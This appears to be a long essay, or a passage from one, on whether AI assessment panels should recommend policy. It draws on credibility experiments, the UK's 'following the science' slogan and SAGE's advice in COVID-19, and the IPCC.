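AI policy has no such threshold, and governments are unlikely to agree on one soon. An AI advisory body could still publish the weights it gives to costs and benefits in each proposal, for example how many serious incidents a licensing system would have to prevent to be worth its cost. Governments could then reject the weights without disputing the panel's evidence.

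### Whether audiences hear one voice

Critics can argue that all these divisions are a fiction. The public hears a famous scientist say that AI is dangerous and doesn't ask which role he is speaking in. Defenders reply that clear roles let people give each statement the weight it deserves. A small calculation shows what the defence depends on. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears a warning should update her odds that a danger is real like this:

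new odds = old odds × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

Suppose she starts at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4. A careful panel would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 30 per cent if it were not, so a warning from the panel should raise her estimate to about 43 per cent. A committed campaigner would warn 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, so the same words should raise it only to about 23 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

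A reader who mistakes the chair's private opinion for a finding of the panel will be too alarmed, and one who discounts the panel's finding because of the open letter will be too calm. Both mistakes come from confusing the chair's views with the panel's, so labelling them separately is a defence only if the reader sees the labels.

Tamsin Edwards, a British climate researcher cited by the Breakthrough Institute, says that when scientists preface a remark as opinion, people routinely ignore the caveat. But she and the scientists Messling and colleagues interviewed were describing their own experience, and nobody had measured what their audiences understood. Journalists sometimes make clear who is speaking and in what role. Transformer twice told its readers that Bengio was speaking as a researcher, and UN News attributed "do not wait" to Guterres.

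Calling the separation a "fiction" is therefore too strong. A government can accept the UN panel's report and reject the Secretary-General's demand, because they come from different people in different documents. The separation is much weaker when the same person presents the assessment and recommends policy, as Bengio does. Guterres could leave before the scientists took questions, but reporters can ask Bengio about the report and his own opinions at the same press conference.

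The UN panel and the AI Safety Report could list their chairs' public policy positions at the front of each report, so that readers can discount those opinions more easily. RealClimate (2024), a site run by climate scientists, endorses the view that scientists do better when they are open about their values and reasons for advocacy. Opponents could quote the list, but they can already find the open letter with a quick search. Other readers would learn which of the chair's statements the panel had never agreed to.

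## Whether recommending a policy costs scientists credibility

Scientists who stay out of policy debates often do so because they expect the public to trust them less if they join in. The reviewers who examined the IPCC in 2010 shared this worry, writing that advocacy could "only hurt" the panel's credibility. If advocacy does reduce trust, that is a practical reason for a panel not to recommend policies, even excellent ones. Researchers have spent more than a decade testing whether it does.

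### One scientist and six Facebook posts

In the summer of 2014 John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional scientist, and one Facebook post under his name. Some participants learned that he was a climate scientist, others that he was a television station's chief meteorologist. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes the six versions of the post:

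1. a recent finding, that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million
2. the risks and impacts of climate change
3. the pros and cons of two policies
4. a call for action on climate change, with no policy named
5. a call to limit emissions from power plants
6. a call to build more nuclear power plants

Participants then rated Wilson's credibility and motives, as well as their own trust in climate scientists or weather forecasters in general. Only the nuclear post lowered his credibility, and only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

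The fifth post called for limiting emissions and did not lower Wilson's credibility, which suggests that recommending a policy is not itself the problem. The third post, the closest to what an assessment panel may write under the rule, earned him no more credibility than the fifth. Kotcher's team concluded that people may object to a particular position rather than to advocacy. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, and some readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote them.

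With about 200 readers for each post, the experiment would probably have missed a loss of credibility smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). The test was also mild. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of Kotcher's co-authors, points out that participants saw Wilson promote an interview about his views but never saw the interview. It adds that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

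### Hand-washing signs and compulsory flu jabs

A follow-up experiment varied how controversial the recommendation was. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, had 2,453 Americans read part of a newspaper article by the same Dr Wilson, on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. The others also proposed a law, either one most people would accept or one that would divide them. For flu, the mild proposal was hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the divisive one was a compulsory yearly flu jab for every American.

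Readers rated Wilson on nine traits, such as honesty and competence, using an eight-point scale. The team later found errors in its data and published new figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019). The table shows how each proposal changed his average score compared with information alone. An asterisk marks a difference that chance would rarely produce.

| Topic | Mild proposal | Divisive proposal |
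|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 |

So advocacy can raise a scientist's credibility, and the IPCC's reviewers were wrong to write that it could "only hurt". The only clear loss of credibility, from recommending compulsory vaccination, was about a quarter of a standard deviation. But each version had only about 200 readers, so the margin of error is almost 0.3 points either way. The marijuana result is therefore consistent with anything from a loss of nearly half a point to a small gain.

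On every topic, readers were more likely to think Wilson wanted to persuade them when he proposed a policy. Readers who thought so rated him the same or slightly higher than those who didn't, after controlling for the other motives they saw in him. His ratings depended more on whether he seemed to want to serve the public. Proposing compulsory vaccination weakened that impression, while the proposals on severe weather strengthened it.

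In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) tested an uncontroversial climate measure, replacing garden tiles with plants. They gave 996 Dutch people an article on it by a fictional professor. In one version he explained the effects, while in the other he also told readers to "get rid of those garden tiles!" His credibility score was slightly higher in the second version, by at most about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. That version also mentioned that he had torn up his own tiles, so readers may have liked the personal touch or the good example rather than the advice.

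Even here, the average hides a small split. Readers who worried about climate change found the advocate more credible than the neutral professor, while readers who worried little found him less credible. If a fifth of an audience gains a point of trust in a scientist, a fifth loses a point and the rest don't move, the average stays the same but the audience becomes more divided. A panel that wants people on both sides of a dispute to accept its findings should care about that division.

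It's less clear what scientists gain by taking this risk. Readers of the advocate's article felt no more obliged to make their gardens greener than the other readers did. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron expected that a scientist endorsing or joining a protest would reduce Americans' support for oil and gas, but found that it didn't.

Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) reviewed this literature in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, they found no consistent evidence that advocacy either strengthens or undermines credibility, trust or support for climate action. That is a fair description of advocacy in general, but the results look more regular when grouped by how popular each recommendation was. Scientists lost credibility for recommending nuclear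 plants and compulsory vaccination, but not for recommending anything that most people liked.

### What people want from scientists

Surveys measure whether people approve of scientists who take part in politics, rather than whether recommending a policy reduces scientists' credibility. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) questioned 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Only 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. About a quarter took no side on such questions.

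In the same survey, 19 per cent disagreed that scientists should communicate their findings to politicians, only four percentage points below the share who opposed advocacy. If these are largely the same people, most opponents of advocacy also dislike much of what the IPCC does within its rule, and a panel can't satisfy them by leaving out recommendations.

The survey can't show that advocacy is safe for scientists' credibility. People who already trusted scientists were the most supportive of their involvement in policy, while conservatives and people on the right tended to disapprove. Respondents were also judging scientists in general, and nobody had told them what the advice would be. Someone who likes the idea of scientists recommending policies may change their mind when a scientist recommends a policy they hate.

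An earlier survey, which van Sebille and colleagues summarise, found even more support. In the United States 74 per cent of the public, and in Germany 70 per cent, thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. Advocacy also made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, though no less honest or trustworthy. A professor who campaigns might accept seeming less objective, but a panel has more to lose because governments set it up to be objective.

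### Claiming that science settles the matter

A scientist can recommend a policy and still admit that the decision involves more than science. Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, tested whether that admission helps the scientist's credibility. They ran experiments on three German disputes, with nearly 2,000 people in each: whether to close schools during a wave of COVID-19, whether to ban domestic flights, and whether to shoot wolves in residential areas.

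Participants read a short news story in which a scientist reported a finding and drew a policy conclusion from it. Some read about a child psychiatrist who favoured keeping schools open, others about an epidemiologist who favoured closing them. Each scientist spoke as an "epistocrat" in one version and an "honest broker" in another. The epistocrat claimed that the finding settled the matter. In that version, the psychiatrist said that school closures were "no longer justifiable" and that politicians must listen to the science. As an honest broker, he cited the same finding and also saw good reasons to keep schools open, but said that society should discuss how to weigh children's suffering against infections.

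The table shows how much more readers trusted the honest broker than the epistocrat, in points on a seven-point scale. The last column, derived from the published coefficients, is for readers who were one standard deviation more opposed to the scientist's advice than average.

| Scientist's advice | Gain in trust on average | Gain among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.28 |
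| Close schools | 0.15 (borderline) | Not significant |
| Keep domestic flights | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Ban domestic flights | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Allow wolves to be shot | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Protect wolves | 0.37 | 0.58 |

In all six cases, opponents also trusted the evidence more when the honest broker presented it. People who already agreed with the scientist mostly didn't care how he presented it. The exception was the psychiatrist who wanted schools open. His supporters trusted him about 0.2 points less when he invited a debate, perhaps because they wanted an ally.

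Both scientists in the experiment recommended a policy, and no third scientist reported only the finding, so the experiment can't show whether recommending a policy reduces trust. It tests conflation, which means presenting a policy choice as if it followed from the findings alone, and it gives good evidence that conflation reduces trust among the people a panel finds hardest to reach. A panel could still recommend policies and avoid this loss of trust by labelling its recommendations as judgements and naming the considerations against them.

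Part of the gain in trust may come from the broker's politeness, since the epistocrat scolds politicians for ignoring studies and the broker does not. Post and Bienzeisler checked this indirectly in the wolf experiment, where the impression that society should debate the pros and cons accounted for all or most of the difference in trust. But they did not measure how rude each scientist seemed or whether the epistocrat changed more minds about the policy.

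The scientist's style also affected trust less than whether readers agreed with him. For each point of difference between a reader's view and the scientist's advice, again on a seven-point scale, trust in him fell by 0.2 to 0.5 points. A reader four points away would trust him about one to two points less, which is more than the broker's courteous style could make up for.

### Taking sides in party politics

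Scientists lose credibility most clearly when they post political views on social media, which no assessment panel is proposing. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg analysed Twitter posts by 98,000 scientists and asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics with different political leanings. Politically neutral academics were rated the most credible, and those with stronger political posts lost more credibility. In an early version of the experiment, 1,700 participants rated both the academic and the research from 1 to 10, according to the University of Bath's *Political posts on X could harm academics' credibility, new study finds*.

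Readers learn more about an author's political allegiance from a political post than from a policy recommendation such as "limit emissions from power plants." Someone who learns that a professor supports the opposing party can guess her views on taxes, immigration and guns, and may wonder whether those views affect her research.

The most revealing evidence comes from a journal's endorsement of a candidate. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, and Zhang (2023) later tested the effect by having some Americans read about the endorsement and others about the journal's planned redesign. According to Post and Bienzeisler, Trump supporters who read about the endorsement thought *Nature* was less well informed on science-related issues and more biased. Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, adds that these readers requested far fewer of its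 articles on vaccine effectiveness and trusted scientists in general less. Trust among Biden supporters barely rose.

An endorsement covers everything a candidate stands for, including matters outside a journal's expertise, so this experiment can't show what a panel would lose by recommending a carbon tax. It does show that an institution's choice, in this case *Nature*'s, damaged trust in scientists who had no part in it. Kotcher's team found no comparable damage to climate scientists from Wilson's posts.

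Readers may not see a panel as neutral even if it recommends no policy. In *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists*, Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte (2024) found that people across the political spectrum hold stereotypes about scientists' politics, such as that they are liberal. These stereotypes strongly affect how people's own politics relate to their trust in scientists. This may partly explain why conservatives rated Wilson lower even when he only reported a measurement.

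### From one scientist to a panel

Apart from the *Nature* study, these experiments tested how the public reacts to individual scientists. None tested an assessment panel, on AI or any other subject. Eos notes that people might have reacted differently to Wilson's advice if it had come from an institution or a professional society. The reaction could be better or worse. Advice that 40 experts from many countries have agreed on is harder to dismiss as one professor's personal cause. But because a panel claims to summarise a whole field, opponents of its advice may conclude that the whole field is against them.

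People also judge a panel by what they expect of it. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who led some participants to believe that climate scientists aim to inform the public and others that they aim to persuade it. A persuasive message lowered trust in the first group and raised it in the second. A panel that promises not to recommend policies leads its readers to expect information, as the first group did, so it would probably lose more trust by making a recommendation than a panel that had never made the promise. Although this is a good reason to keep the promise, it is a poor reason to make it, because a panel that announced from the start that it would recommend policies, as Britain's vaccine committee does, might lose no trust by doing so.

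Panels also write for a different audience, mainly ministries, whose officials read on behalf of governments that often have a position already. In that respect, these officials are more like the committed opponents in the German experiments than the average reader. A rating on a seven-point scale does not predict whether a ministry will stop funding a panel or refuse to back its report.

How much the opponents matter depends on how the panel is set up. At the IPCC, where a single government can hold up a sentence, the most hostile delegation's reaction matters more than the average reaction. The UN's AI panel faces no such veto and only needs enough support in the General Assembly to keep its mandate, so it could survive annoying a few governments, though probably not the same large group every year.

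Panels would also make more than one recommendation. Suppose that a report contains ten and that 15 per cent of readers strongly oppose each one. If opposition to each were independent of opposition to the others, only 20 per cent of readers (0.85¹⁰) would finish the report without strongly opposing any of them. The same people tend to object to several, so the share would be higher. An experiment with a single Facebook post can't measure this cumulative effect, which could be a better argument for the rule than any result so far.

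If AI follows the pattern of flu and nuclear power, advising companies to report serious incidents would do little harm to a panel's credibility, while calling for a ban on superintelligence would damage it considerably among people who oppose a ban. This is a guess, but researchers could test it before the UN panel's full report comes out in 2027 by giving readers the same chapter with one of three endings: the findings alone, a conditional statement, or a recommendation. They would need about 400 readers for each ending to reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If opponents of a ban make up a fifth of the public, detecting the same difference among them would take about 2,000 readers for each ending, or 6,000 in all. Recruiting enough officials would be much harder.

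## Whether the rule protects AI assessment from what happened in COVID-19

In the German experiments, people read one short news story in which a scientist claimed that a finding settled a policy. In spring 2020, British ministers told the public something similar when they said they were "following the science" in closing schools and telling people to stay at home. Those decisions weighed infections against schooling and income, which no scientific finding can do by itself. If presenting those decisions as science turned people against scientists, AI panels have a strong reason not to recommend policy. But Britain's scientific advisers were already supposed to leave policy to ministers, which makes Britain a difficult example for defenders of the rule.

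### A slogan and a committee

The main advisers met as the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government convenes in a crisis. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, states that SAGE "does not formulate policy" and advises only on scientific matters. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. The economic effects of lockdowns were outside SAGE's remit, and the government set up no similar group to study them.

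Ministers used some version of the slogan at 15 of the 30 press conferences they held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett mainly objects that it made scientific advice sound like the only influence on policy, when ministers also had to consider the economy and much else. This hid ministers' responsibility and may have contributed to the abuse some scientists received. The slogan also suggested that scientists had one settled view, so people struggled to understand why policy kept changing. Vallance told the inquiry that the phrase was a bad choice because "it elided the advice with the policy".

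Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed. He said that politicians had considered the scientists' advice and then made a decision. He may well have been right about the meetings, but the public couldn't check, because the government didn't publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May 2020 and never published the economic advice that ministers received.

The slogan should have seemed doubtful even without the minutes. *Should science lead*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that other governments also claimed to be led by scientific advice and adopted very different measures, most famously Sweden's. Some of them may have misread the evidence or faced different conditions, but the evidence was probably also consistent with more than one policy.

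Ministers could have been more candid without losing much. On 23 April 2020 Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, told the public that she would use the best scientific advice available but that "the science will never be exact", so her government would also have to make careful judgements. Hallett gives this as an example of getting the balance right.

### Light and heavy advice

SAGE did not always keep to its stated role. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021), a philosopher's study of its minutes, distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which sets out what different actions would achieve without endorsing any of them, from "normatively heavy" advice, which endorses a course of action. The rule against prescribing policy is roughly a rule in favour of light advice, though even light advice involves some value judgements, such as which options to mention.

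Birch found that SAGE's advice was mostly light until the end of February 2020 and then became heavier.

| Date in 2020 | What the advisers wrote | Kind of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Whether to start with strict measures or add them later "is a political decision" | Light |
| 5 March | "The science supports" isolating infected people and their families | On the border |
| 16 March | A modelling subgroup agreed that a strategy including school closures "should be followed as soon as practical" | Heavy |
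| 18 March | The evidence "supports implementing school closures on a national level" | Heavy in context |
| 21 September | A shortlist of five measures, with advice to adopt a package | On the border |

The first entry, on whether to begin with strict measures, is what Birch calls a mixed judgement. It depends partly on how much people value their freedom and partly on how the virus would spread with and without those measures. Ministers therefore need evidence from scientists to make the judgement, but scientists can't make it on that evidence alone.

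Birch argues that when advisers make such a judgement themselves, they open an "accountability gap". Voters can't remove the advisers, and ministers can say only that they trusted them, so nobody has to defend the view that overwhelmed hospitals would be worse than months of closed schools. This is a better argument for the rule than anything in the experiments on trust, because it would hold even if the public trusted scientists completely.

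It also makes the slogan look a little less dishonest. The press conferences that the inquiry examined began on 17 March, the day after the modelling subgroup's recommendation. When ministers said they were following the science on schools, they were doing what scientists had recommended.

Birch thinks that heavy advice was right in mid-March all the same. He would allow it in a grave emergency when three conditions hold:

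1. The advisers have good reason to believe that one action is the best available way to avert a terrible outcome.
2. A neutral list of options would not reliably lead ministers to take that action.
3. The outcome would be catastrophic enough to outweigh the duty to keep decisions accountable.

Birch's evidence for the second condition is the September shortlist. The government adopted one of the five measures, advice to work from home, and added milder measures of its own. Infections kept rising, and England went into another lockdown in the autumn. Birch argues that a single clear recommendation would have been harder to evade.

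The first condition is harder to use. In early March SAGE endorsed a milder strategy, partly because it feared that suppressing the virus completely would cause a worse wave in the autumn. That fear rested on pessimistic assumptions, including that no vaccine would arrive in time. Birch says SAGE's belief in the milder strategy wasn't justified, so his exception didn't cover it. But the advisers presumably thought it was, and a condition that people can apply correctly only in hindsight won't restrain them. His other safeguard is more practical. Advisers who recommend an action should also describe the circumstances in which everyone would regret taking it, so ministers can decide whether to accept that risk.

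### One metre or two

In the summer of 2020 the UK government reviewed its advice that people stay two metres apart. The review is a good test of how to separate findings from choices, because both were fairly simple. *Fortieth SAGE meeting on Covid-19, 4th June 2020* (2020) estimated that the risk of catching the virus was 2 to 10 times as high at one metre as at two, with "significant uncertainty". SAGE went beyond this estimate and continued to advise staying at least two metres apart where possible, though it added that people shouldn't treat two metres as an absolute rule.

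The UK government's *Review of two metre social distancing guidance* (2020) considered the estimate alongside the economic cost. Industry bodies expected pubs, restaurants and similar businesses to earn 30 per cent of normal revenue at two metres, but 60 to 75 per cent at one. The reviewers judged that precautions such as screens, better ventilation and face coverings could make one metre about as safe as two, but acknowledged that nobody could say precisely how much these precautions would help.

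Falling infections made the change easier to defend. In *Prime Minister's statement to the House on COVID-19*, Johnson (2020) said on 23 June that about 1 in 400 people in England had the virus four weeks earlier, and 1 in 1,700 in the first half of June. If one metre is four times as risky as two, a customer sitting one metre from a stranger in June ran about the same risk as one sitting two metres away in May. At the top of SAGE's range, the June customer ran more than twice the May customer's risk.

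The effect on the epidemic is a separate matter. Let R be the number of people each infected person goes on to infect, *s* the share of infections that happen in encounters where people would move from two metres to one, and *k* the extra risk at one metre. Then, roughly,

new R = R × (1 − *s* + *s* × *k*)

SAGE put R for the UK at 0.7 to 0.9. If R starts at 0.8 and *s* is 10 per cent (an invented figure), a *k* of 2 raises R to 0.88 and the epidemic still shrinks. A *k* of 10 raises R to 1.52 and the epidemic grows quickly. The epidemic starts to grow once *k* passes 3.5, which is well inside SAGE's range. So the case for one metre depended heavily on the precautions, and nobody could measure their effect.

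Even a precise value for *k* wouldn't have determined the policy, because someone still had to decide how many infections to accept in order to reopen pubs. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Following the science in the COVID-19 pandemic* makes the same point about economic studies, where nobody can put a value on lives "merely by following the science".

A minister could have presented these facts in several ways. The wordings below are invented.

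| Presentation | Wording |
|---|---|
| With conflation, for the change | "The science now shows that one metre is safe, so the rule will change." |
| With conflation, against it | "The science says two metres, so the rule must stay." |
| Without conflation | "One metre is 2 to 10 times as risky as two without precautions. Our advisers think precautions can remove most of that extra risk, but they can't measure how much. Pubs could earn about twice as much at one metre. We think the jobs are worth the remaining risk, and we will reverse the change if infections climb." |

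Johnson's statement was closer to the third version than his critics acknowledged. He said the old rule made life impossible for large parts of the economy, spoke of "difficult judgments", and promised each step would be reversible. He also told people to keep two metres apart where they could. But he attributed the review to "our experts" and mentioned neither SAGE nor its estimate of the extra risk at one metre. Eight days earlier, according to the transcript *Edward Argar* (2020), a health minister had told Parliament that the government kept its guidance under review so that it "reflects the latest advice" from SAGE.

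The review also muddled the roles. The senior civil servant at 10 Downing Street led it, and the panel included the chief scientific adviser, the chief medical officer and the Treasury's chief economic adviser. The panel concluded that the guidance "should change". Two scientists who were supposed to advise on evidence had joined a body that recommended a policy partly on economic grounds. But the summary showed the economic figures, so readers could see that the recommendation rested on more than epidemiology.

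Some of the critics also conflated the two. Independent SAGE (2020), which a former chief scientific adviser, David King, had set up to give advice in public, complained that the government had bypassed SAGE's recommendation by commissioning its own review "alongside economic advice". But ministers are supposed to consider economic advice. In *Covid-19*, a news story for the *BMJ*, Rimmer quotes King as saying that the infection rate was "still far too high to consider this". Whether a rate is too high depends on what would have to be given up to lower it. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist who advised SAGE, made a fairer complaint in the same story when she asked the government to publish all the evidence it had used.

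### What happened to trust

The best long-running data on trust in scientists come from the United States, where trust was rising before the pandemic. SouthGATV's *Whether you trust scientists may depend on your political party, survey says* reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 86 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public interest, up from 76 per cent three years earlier. The parties already differed, with 43 per cent of Democrats and 27 per cent of Republicans expressing "a great deal" of confidence. According to *The surprising truth about trust in science*, Pew's overall figure then fell from 87 per cent in 2020 to 73 per cent in 2023.

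The latest survey, of 5,111 adults in October 2025 according to The Spokesman-Review, shows little further change, and overall confidence is roughly where it was in December 2021. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 90 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The gap has been about this wide in every survey since 2021, and Republican confidence is still far below its level when the pandemic began. Most of the decline therefore happened in the pandemic's first two years, and little of it has been reversed.

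Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee blame part of what happened in COVID-19 on hidden value choices. In *In Covid's Wake* (2025), they argue that planners before the pandemic had doubted whether closing schools and businesses would work and had warned about the costs, but that leaders adopted such measures without weighing those costs openly. They also argue that prominent scientists tried to discredit critics when they should have answered them. Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health when the pandemic began, conceded something similar in 2023. He said that public-health officials had attached infinite value to saving a life and none to the disruption of people's lives. These were value judgements that no epidemiological model could have supplied.

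There are at least three other explanations for the fall in trust, though none of them is entirely separate from conflation.

The first is polarisation. If Republicans lost confidence because pandemic policy became a party issue, the wording of the advice may have mattered little. But conflation would also produce a partisan loss of confidence. In the German experiments it reduced trust mainly among people who opposed the scientist's advice, and many opponents of lockdowns in the United States were Republicans. Either explanation would produce roughly the pattern that Pew found, so the party figures can't distinguish between them.

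The second is changing evidence. BBC News reports that advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading, and that Vallance said scientists had been "wrong" to think they could use measures precisely enough to produce a manageable summer wave. Such mistakes would have reduced trust in scientists somewhat, whatever slogan the government used. But someone who has heard that the government is simply following the science will blame the science when the policy changes.

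Treating a scenario as a prediction can also make sound modelling look like a mistake. In the autumn of 2020, British modellers produced "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe how bad things could realistically become if nobody acted. The government used them to help justify a second lockdown. According to Hallett, politicians and newspapers then attacked the modellers when events didn't match the scenarios, though the modellers had never offered them as predictions.

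The third explanation, political attacks on scientists, looks weak on its own. The Daily Climate's *Public trust in science faces political challenges* summarises research which found that attacks during Donald Trump's first term did not significantly erode trust, and that some groups' confidence rose. Attacks may have eroded trust more once people resented lockdowns.

Americans also lost confidence in other civic institutions over the same period, and the way scientists presented policy can hardly explain all of that loss. Conflation probably did some damage, but nobody has measured how much. Macedo and Lee's evidence and the Pew figures are mainly American, while the most thorough official study of the slogan is British, so together they are not a test of the slogan's own effect.

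### The argument for applying the lesson to AI

People who defend the rule for AI panels can draw on this history in a short argument:

1. Conflating findings with policy choices lowered trust in scientists during COVID-19.
2. The rule prevents conflation.
3. AI assessment faces the same danger.
4. So the rule will protect AI assessment from a similar loss of trust.

The first premise is plausible, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Defenders could replace it with Birch's point about accountability. Voters need to know who made a choice to punish or reward anyone for it, and conflation hides this, whatever its effect on trust.

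The second premise is false as it stands, because a rule for panels doesn't bind ministers. SAGE was supposed to advise without making policy, and ministers still conflated its advice with their own choices. A defender might answer that SAGE broke the rule in March 2020 by recommending school closures, so ministers were only repeating what it had told them. That is a fair reply for March, but it works less well for the autumn, when the modellers wrote conditional scenarios and the government presented them as forecasts.

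The rule may even make conflation more tempting. Brown and Havstad argue that a scientific body with great public authority and little public accountability is an attractive target for political use. A minister who wants to avoid responsibility for an unpopular law gains more by citing a panel with no apparent stake in the matter than by citing a campaigner, so a better reputation for neutrality makes a panel more useful for this purpose.

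The rule still offers some protection. It stops the panel's own authors from conflating findings with policy, and it lets readers check a politician's claim against the report. If a minister says that scientists have called for a ban and the report contains no such call, a journalist can quickly find this out. Nobody could check claims about SAGE's advice this way in April 2020, because its minutes were still secret. Publishing their reports protects the AI panels at least as much as the rule does.

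A panel's leaders could protect it further by correcting officials who misuse its findings. Angela McLean, who became the government's chief scientific adviser in 2023, told the inquiry that press conferences had made the misunderstanding worse, because scientists stood beside ministers and nobody represented the other kinds of evidence. It is also hard for scientists to correct a prime minister when they share a platform. The UN panel's co-chairs were better placed to correct officials in July 2026, because the Secretary-General left before they took questions.

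### Climate science and the disconnect problem

The rule against recommending policy has had a longer test at the IPCC, where it didn't prevent what Brown and Havstad call the "disconnect problem": severe and lasting discord between the scientific assessment of a political issue and what politicians do about it. Climate change is their main case. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, yet politicians have gone on disputing both the findings and the scientists' authority.

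Brown and Havstad partly blame the IPCC's claim to be free of values, which they think fails to convince because people on both sides know everyone involved has a stake in the issue. They also describe how activists cite the consensus while their opponents cite other scientists, and how members of the public who can't judge between them lose faith in experts generally. On their account, the politicians who reject climate science claim to have science on their side, so they aren't rejecting science as such.

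Defenders of the rule can reply that climate science might have fared worse without it. If the IPCC had spent three decades recommending carbon taxes, opponents of those taxes would have had another reason to dismiss its temperature records. Governments might also have stopped taking part. The reply is reasonable, but it can't be confirmed, because there was no second IPCC that made recommendations to compare with the first. Anyone would expect continued controversy whether the rule had done nothing or had halved the damage.

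A panel cannot remove many of the causes of the disconnect by changing how it words its reports. Brown and Havstad cite research on how industries manufactured doubt about smoking and warming, and they note that cutting emissions requires cooperation between countries that will suffer very unequally. A coal company would have the same reasons to attack the IPCC whether or not its reports recommended anything. The climate case therefore shows that the rule is not enough to keep a science out of politics, but it doesn't show whether the rule helps.

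### How AI assessment differs

The third premise, that AI panels face the same danger, depends on how similar their position is to SAGE's. SAGE advised one state and its devolved governments, and its advice could become an order within days. It endorsed national school closures on 18 March 2020, and schools closed on 20 March. Angry parents had an obvious group of scientists to blame. The UN panel and the AI Safety Report advise many governments, none of which has to act on the advice. Any resulting law will probably come years later, so few people will connect a change in their own lives with either report.

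Having many governments as readers also makes it easier to expose one that presents a policy choice as a scientific finding. If one government says that the UN panel's report requires strict licensing and another cites the same report while rejecting licensing, they can't both be just "following the science". This protection is limited because most people hear mainly from their own government. British voters could look to Sweden's example in 2020, but the slogan was still widely used.

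Disagreement among AI experts makes claims about what "the science says" easier to refute, because a well-known researcher will usually say the opposite within hours. But it also means that every politician can find an expert who agrees with them. Opponents of climate policy had to look hard for scientists who doubted that people were warming the planet, while anyone who wants to dismiss or stress the risk of losing control of AI can find distinguished researchers who share their view. The confusion that Brown and Havstad describe could therefore arise in AI without anyone manufacturing doubt.

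How a panel reports disagreement may matter more than whether it recommends policy. SAGE's minutes gave a consensus view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on its modelling subgroup, told the inquiry that a single view gives policymakers too few options and steers them towards one course of action. A panel can have this effect without recommending any policy. The AI Safety Report's practice of setting out what different groups of experts believe protects against this better than the rule does, and the rule doesn't require it.

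The OECD scenarios in the 2026 AI Safety Report are also open to misuse. A minister could present the one with the fastest progress as a forecast to justify emergency powers, or the slowest to justify doing nothing. If progress then differed from that scenario, the report might be blamed, as Britain's modellers were. The report could make this less likely by stating beside each scenario what it assumes and what evidence would rule it out.

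The situation would most resemble COVID-19 in an emergency. Suppose AI agents were spreading through hospital and power networks, and researchers knew of one measure likely to stop them. Birch's exception would seem to permit the UN panel to tell governments to take that measure. But his first condition would be hard to meet, because experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether an emergency has begun, and those most worried may think one began years ago. His second condition requires judging whether each government would choose well from a list of options, which a panel that advises nearly every country can't do.

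Birch's exception covers only situations that put a significant part of a country's population in immediate danger. The summer's breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face was serious but did not create that level of danger, so the exception does not allow the panel to prescribe policy in its ordinary reports. Governments that want urgent instructions in a real AI emergency would do better to decide beforehand which national bodies will give them, who may declare the emergency, and who is accountable for the orders.
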